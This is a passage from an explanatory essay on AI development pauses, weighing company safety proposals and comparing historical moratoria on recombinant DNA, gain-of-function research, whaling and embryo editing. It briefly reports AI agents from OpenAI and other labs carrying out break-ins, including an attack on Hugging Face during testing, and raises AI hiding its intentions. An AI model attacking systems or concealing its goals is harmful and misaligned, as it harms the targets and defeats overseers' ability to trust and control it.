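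A moving limit has an advantage over a conditional ban because it largely avoids Dean Ball's objection that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe without building one. Companies could build up to each limit and study the result before asking to go further. (Ball is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, according to Axios.) Karnofsky and Carlsmith favour stopping and restarting for similar reasons. But the method works only if the model at each limit is safe to study, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them.

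### Does this language protect a race?

Mowshowitz makes the charge most directly in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to set this example, and that its rivals copy the racing as well as the safety practices. If those practices are still nowhere near safe enough, as he believes, they do not justify the race to superintelligence.

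Amodei denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he concedes that it works better for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the strategy works to some extent for companies that are not leading, which weakens the case for trying to lead.

Both companies have given up some competitive advantage. OpenAI gave its competitors useful information, and Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks, even though Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Companies that cared only about winning would not have done this, but the sacrifices were small. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors apparently did not expect the slowdown to hurt much, though one morning's share price is weak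 evidence.

The companies are right that they would lose the lead if they stopped alone. Amodei puts the American lead over China at six to twelve months at most, and American rivals would overtake sooner. It is less certain that the new leaders would be less careful. Every company can believe that it is the careful one, but the summer's break-ins involved AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The argument applies to a law that binds every American company only with respect to China, and it doesn't apply to a treaty that binds China too.

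In July, Stop the AI Race demanded that the companies promise to pause if every other major laboratory did. Their response would show how much of their reluctance comes from fear of rivals, because anyone who objects only to pausing alone could make the promise at almost no risk. Amodei's essay suggests that he would hesitate. He calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, and two of his reasons, the benefits of AI and his confidence that it can be made safe, would still apply if every rival stopped. Altman and Brockman also give reasons to keep building that are unrelated to competitors.

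The critics are right that these proposals protect continued development, which both companies openly say they want. It is harder to show that the proposals protect a race. Pachocki wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". A low enough shared limit would slow OpenAI along with everyone else, but nobody has yet proposed a specific number.

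## What became of earlier scientific and environmental moratoria

If governments halted AI development, somebody would later have to let it resume. Others share Bostrom's fear that a short moratorium would become a permanent ban. In the September 2023 forum debate, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose restrictions with no fixed end that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He didn't find it particularly plausible that such a halt would last forever, but he thought the risk worth mentioning.

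### How a temporary halt could outlast its purpose

Barnett described three ways governments could end up with an open-ended halt. They could choose it from the start, regulate so strictly that development was legal but practically impossible, or keep extending a halt they had meant to be short. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, for example, Germany ordered a three-month moratorium that became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. The last one shut in 2023.

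According to this argument, a halt can become permanent even if everyone acts in good faith. A halt needs inspectors, whose salaries depend on it. It also attracts allies who never shared the original fear, such as workers whose jobs AI would take. When researchers meet the condition for restarting, these people can honestly ask for another. There will always be another to ask for, because nobody can strictly prove that an AI isn't hiding its intentions.

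An official deciding whether to approve a system has more to fear from approving it than from refusing. Everyone will know she approved a system that causes a disaster, but patients who die because she refused one that would have cured them will never learn that she was involved. In *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander mentions a similar view of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that regulation usually prevents bad things but also prevents good ones. American nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990, though Alexander exaggerates when he writes that the commission let nobody build a nuclear plant between 1975 and 2023, since several plants opened in those years.

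Barnett added a reason specific to AI. Chips keep getting cheaper during a halt, so the longer it lasts, the bigger the jump in ability when companies can train again. Officials would therefore have more reason to be nervous about restarting after ten years than after one.

### Would commercial pressure end it first?

Barnett also gave a good reason to doubt that a halt would last. He compared AI to tax havens. Most governments would gain if every country taxed capital properly, but havens survive because any country that undercuts the others attracts their money. A country that resumed AI development while the others waited might gain far more than a tax haven does. Resuming would also get cheaper over time. In 2023 a training run of 10²⁴ operations cost about $1 million, and he thought that this much computation might eventually be enough for human-level AI. *Muddling along is more likely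 than dystopia* quotes his conclusion that keeping a halt in place in the long run would probably require "a worldwide police state".

Both of his predictions could come true if cautious countries kept extending their halt until a less cautious one overtook them. But the predictions are in tension, because the more profitable it is to restart, the less reason there is to fear that nobody will. *AI pause will likely backfire* predicts that a pause would push research underground and into countries with looser rules, in which case the halt could remain law long after it had failed in practice.

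*Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that a halt is less likely to lead to a police state than to a future in which regulation stifles one field while the rest of society carries on as before, much as happened with nuclear power. This lessens the worry about tyranny but makes a permanent halt easier to imagine, because people would tolerate one more readily if they noticed little loss from it.

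Some advocates think a first halt would make later ones easier. According to *AI pause the case for ASAP*, a major obstacle is that people believe a pause is impossible, and pausing once would leave behind the machinery for doing it and proof that institutions can control technology. If that is right, ending a halt too early would be a less serious mistake, since governments could impose another. A critic could reply that Barnett's worry is about machinery that makes halts easier to start.

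### Four halts

People have been making both predictions about AI without a single AI moratorium to test them on. Other fields have had several.

| Halt | Condition for ending it | Who judged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA experiments, from July 1974 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate ways to contain them | Scientists at the Asilomar conference, then the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Most work resumed under safety rules in 1975 and 1976 |
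| US funding for gain-of-function research, from October 2014 | A new federal policy | The US government, with two advisory bodies | Ended in December 2017 |
| Commercial whaling, agreed in 1982 | None, but a reassessment by 1990 | Member governments, by a three-quarters vote | Still in force |
| Births from edited human embryos, after 2018 | Safety and, in some proposals, broad public agreement | Each country separately | No country is known to have approved one |

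### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In July 1974, the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. The first kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would give them DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours. Berg and his colleagues feared that the altered bacteria would escape and infect people. The letter had no legal force and set no end date, but it called for an international meeting early the next year.

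About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could go ahead if the precautions matched the risk. For riskier experiments, that meant more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They kept a few of the most dangerous experiments off limits. In June 1976, the NIH turned these principles into rules for the research it funded. It relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

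The scientists had found precautions that they thought were good enough, though nobody had proved that recombinant DNA was safe. They were judging their own field, and nearly all of them wanted to return to it.

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT. A panel of local residents heard evidence for several months and recommended letting the work proceed with extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977. Cambridge thus got a kind of public buy-in, which the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence also demands, without a referendum. But scientists elsewhere had already started such experiments, with no sign of harm, before the residents approved them.

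### The gain-of-function pause

On 17 October 2014, after several accidents at American laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped releasing new money for research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or better at spreading between mammals. It asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily, and the head of an agency could exempt urgent work.

The pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy. A federal advisory board on dangerous biology would draft recommendations, and the National Research Council would hold a conference to discuss them. The government allowed six months for these steps and three more to write the policy, and hoped to finish within a year.

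The US pause on funding gain-of-function research lasted 38 months. According to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), it ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department published a framework for reviewing such projects. From then on, a multidisciplinary panel would review any proposal likely to create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic before the NIH could fund it.

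The condition for ending the gain-of-function pause is the closest precedent for the Sanders-Casar bill, whose pause would end once a new department had staff and rules. Both conditions require officials to write a policy, but neither requires anyone to show that the danger has passed. The gain-of-function officials took more than three times as long as planned, even though they were not trying to prolong the pause. The bill would give a harder job to a department that doesn't exist yet.

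Some scientists thought the pause ended too soon. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* quoted one critic who was "not persuaded" that the research would do more good than harm. The NIH's director, Francis Collins, played down the change because the agency had kept funding some of these experiments during the pause. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that researchers were relieved and keen to resume, though some experts said the framework left open how to publish the results responsibly.

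In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new pause on dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy. This fits the prediction that a government that has paused once will find it easier to pause again.

### Whaling and the promised reassessment

Whaling is the hardest case for Barnett's critics to explain. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, a body of governments that regulates whaling, set commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. In its *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, the Commission promised to keep the decision "under review, based upon the best scientific advice" and, by 1990 at the latest, to assess its effects on whales and "consider modification".

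The members only had to consider a change by that deadline. The limits were to be zero in the first season "and thereafter", so the ban would continue if the members disagreed. Many people missed this. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, for example, described a moratorium "from 1986 to 1990", to continue afterwards if the commission's scientists recommended it.

Governments that voted for the commercial whaling moratorium had described it as temporary. *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (Morishita, 2013) collects their statements. Spain called the decision "just a temporary interruption", and Britain said in 1981 that it had in mind "a moratorium and not a permanent ban". Britain might consider lifting the ban if it was shown "beyond a reasonable doubt" that some whaling could safely resume, and if there were satisfactory ways of killing whales. The 2023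 letter on pausing AI also required proof beyond a reasonable doubt for its safety protocols.

The commission's Scientific Committee missed the deadline, but over about eight years it developed a method for calculating how many whales hunters could take from a stock without endangering it, even if earlier counts were wrong or an environmental disaster struck. The committee unanimously recommended the method in 1993, but the governments declined to adopt it. The committee's British chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned and told The Independent that the reasons "were nothing to do with science, they were political".

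The commission adopted the method a year later but still did not allow whaling. Its members had agreed that inspectors must first be able to check that hunters kept to the limits. This was a reasonable demand, since Soviet fleets had hidden about 180,000 catches in the decades before the moratorium. The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* lists the issues they then negotiated, including observers on ships, a DNA register of every whale killed, animal welfare and who would pay. In 2005 Japan proposed a scheme that would have lifted the moratorium, but it lost by 29 votes to 23. A year later, the working group reported an impasse and recommended no further collective work.

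Morishita, a Japanese fisheries scientist who later chaired the International Whaling Commission, alleges that whenever the whaling countries accepted a condition, their opponents proposed another. The opponents blamed the whaling countries for resisting international observers and the cost of enforcement. Morishita also presents the inspection scheme as a new obstacle introduced in 1994, but according to the commission's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994), members had already noted at an earlier meeting that more steps were needed. Hammond's testimony is harder to dismiss because he came from a country that opposed whaling, but it covers only the refusal in 1993.

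Many governments had also changed what they wanted. The UK Government came to oppose all whaling except limited hunting by indigenous peoples. In the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 2018-5* (2018), the members agreed that their task was to restore whales to "pre-industrial levels", a much stricter test than whether hunters can safely take a few. The resolution passed by 40 votes to 27, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 13 September 2018* (2018). A better way of counting whales makes no difference to someone who thinks it wrong to kill them for profit.

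People disagree about whether this broke a promise. The governments of 1982 could not bind their successors to keep treating whales as a fishery, and voters are entitled to change their minds, but the countries that had been told to wait for the science had reason to feel cheated. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial hunting in its own waters. In a statement on its withdrawal, Japan (2020) blamed members with "zero tolerance" for whaling. Norway and Iceland have also hunted commercially, according to NOAA Fisheries' *International Whaling Commission*, which still describes the moratorium as "a temporary ban".

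The latest attempt to reopen the 40-year-old moratorium on commercial whaling failed on 2 October 2026, when a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales was withdrawn on the last day of a meeting in Tasmania (Alberts, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*).

### Edited embryos

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. The twins could pass the changes on to their children. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

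The following March, eighteen scientists and ethicists called in the journal *Nature* for a global moratorium on creating children this way. One of them, Paul Berg, had written his letter on recombinant DNA 45 years earlier. They said they did not want a permanent ban. After an initial period of perhaps five years, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, weighed the case openly and found broad agreement among its citizens. Laboratory research could continue throughout.

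Governments never agreed on a global moratorium on heritable human genome editing, and restrictions still vary by country. Many countries had banned it long before 2018. Since 2015, the US Congress has used a clause in its annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it. The clause expires with each spending law, and Congress has repeatedly renewed it. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the clause, but the full committee restored it within weeks.

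The suggested five years ran out in 2024, and in May 2025 several organisations of gene therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year moratorium. The organisers of an international summit in London had concluded in 2023 that the practice was still unacceptable "at this time", partly because nobody had shown it to be safe. A conditional ban is supposed to continue until its condition is met, which is a simpler explanation for the new request than the endless extension that Barnett predicted.

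The condition may be very hard to meet, for the reason Dean Ball gives about superintelligence. Experiments on embryos can show whether an edit hit the right gene, but not how the person will be at fifty or whether their grandchildren will be healthy. Nobody can find that out without letting people with edited genes be born. Meanwhile, few families lose much by waiting, since most couples at risk of passing on a serious disease can have their embryos tested instead.

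### Who wanted the work to resume

Naming a reviewer did not guarantee that a moratorium would end. The whaling commission had an excellent reviewer that finished its task but was ignored because it could only advise. The board that reviewed gain-of-function research could also only advise, but the government wanted a policy that would let the research continue.

Deadlines were also an unreliable guide to whether a moratorium would end. The gain-of-function pause ended more than two years after its target date, while the whaling moratorium continued past its deadline. The American clause on embryos comes up for renewal every year. A field's small size did not always help end a moratorium either. Berg's colleagues could settle most of their differences in one conference, but whaling was also a small industry, so most of the governments voting on it had no whalers to answer to.

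The best explanation for the four outcomes is whether the people who could end each halt wanted the activity to resume. Biologists and the agencies that funded them did. Most members of the whaling commission came to oppose a return to whaling, and many people object to designing children even if doctors could do it safely.

On this reading, a moratorium on AI would be easiest to lift if fear of losing control were the only thing keeping it in place. Proof that superintelligence could be controlled would not persuade voters who opposed it for other reasons, just as whale counts did not persuade opponents of whaling. In the 2025 poll, 30% of Americans already said nobody should ever build superhuman AI.

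The voting rule determines how many members it takes to keep a halt going. Lifting the whaling moratorium requires three-quarters of the votes, so if all 89 member governments voted, 23 could keep it in place. Under MIRI's draft treaty, either the United States or China could block a higher compute limit alone. Advocates who want a temporary halt could specify what happens if the review is late or the members disagree, instead of only requiring members to consider a change, as the 1982 whaling decision did.

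### What four cases can't settle

Two of the four halts ended and two have not. Even for a random sample of four, the 95% confidence interval for the share of halts that end would run from about 7% to 93%. These four were not chosen at random. They are famous, partly because people still argue about them, while an uneventful moratorium that ended on time is easy to forget.

The classifications are also debatable. Barnett counted the 1958 nuclear test moratorium as one that became a lasting ban because a treaty on testing followed in 1963, but the Soviet Union had ended the moratorium in 1961 by resuming tests. One could also leave out the restrictions on embryo editing, which were never a single moratorium, or count the gain-of-function pause as unfinished because a president revived it.

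AI also differs from all four in ways that make an early end to a moratorium more likely. The biotechnology industry barely existed in 1974, and whaling was in decline by 1982. A halt to AI would cost some of the world's most valuable companies a large part of their expected profits, and those companies would lobby to end it from the first day. Many governments also expect AI to matter a great deal to their armed forces, so they could fear losing a war if a rival kept developing it. Whaling had no such military importance.

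Concealment matters more for superintelligence than it did for earlier moratoria. He Jiankui edited his embryos in secret, and the Soviet whaling fleets showed that a country can hide even a factory ship full of whales. A better algorithm or a small group of chips would be far easier to hide. Whales can recover while Japan, Norway and Iceland hunt some of them, but a ban on superintelligence would probably fail if three capable countries ignored it. It would then have ended without anyone deciding that the conditions for ending it were met.
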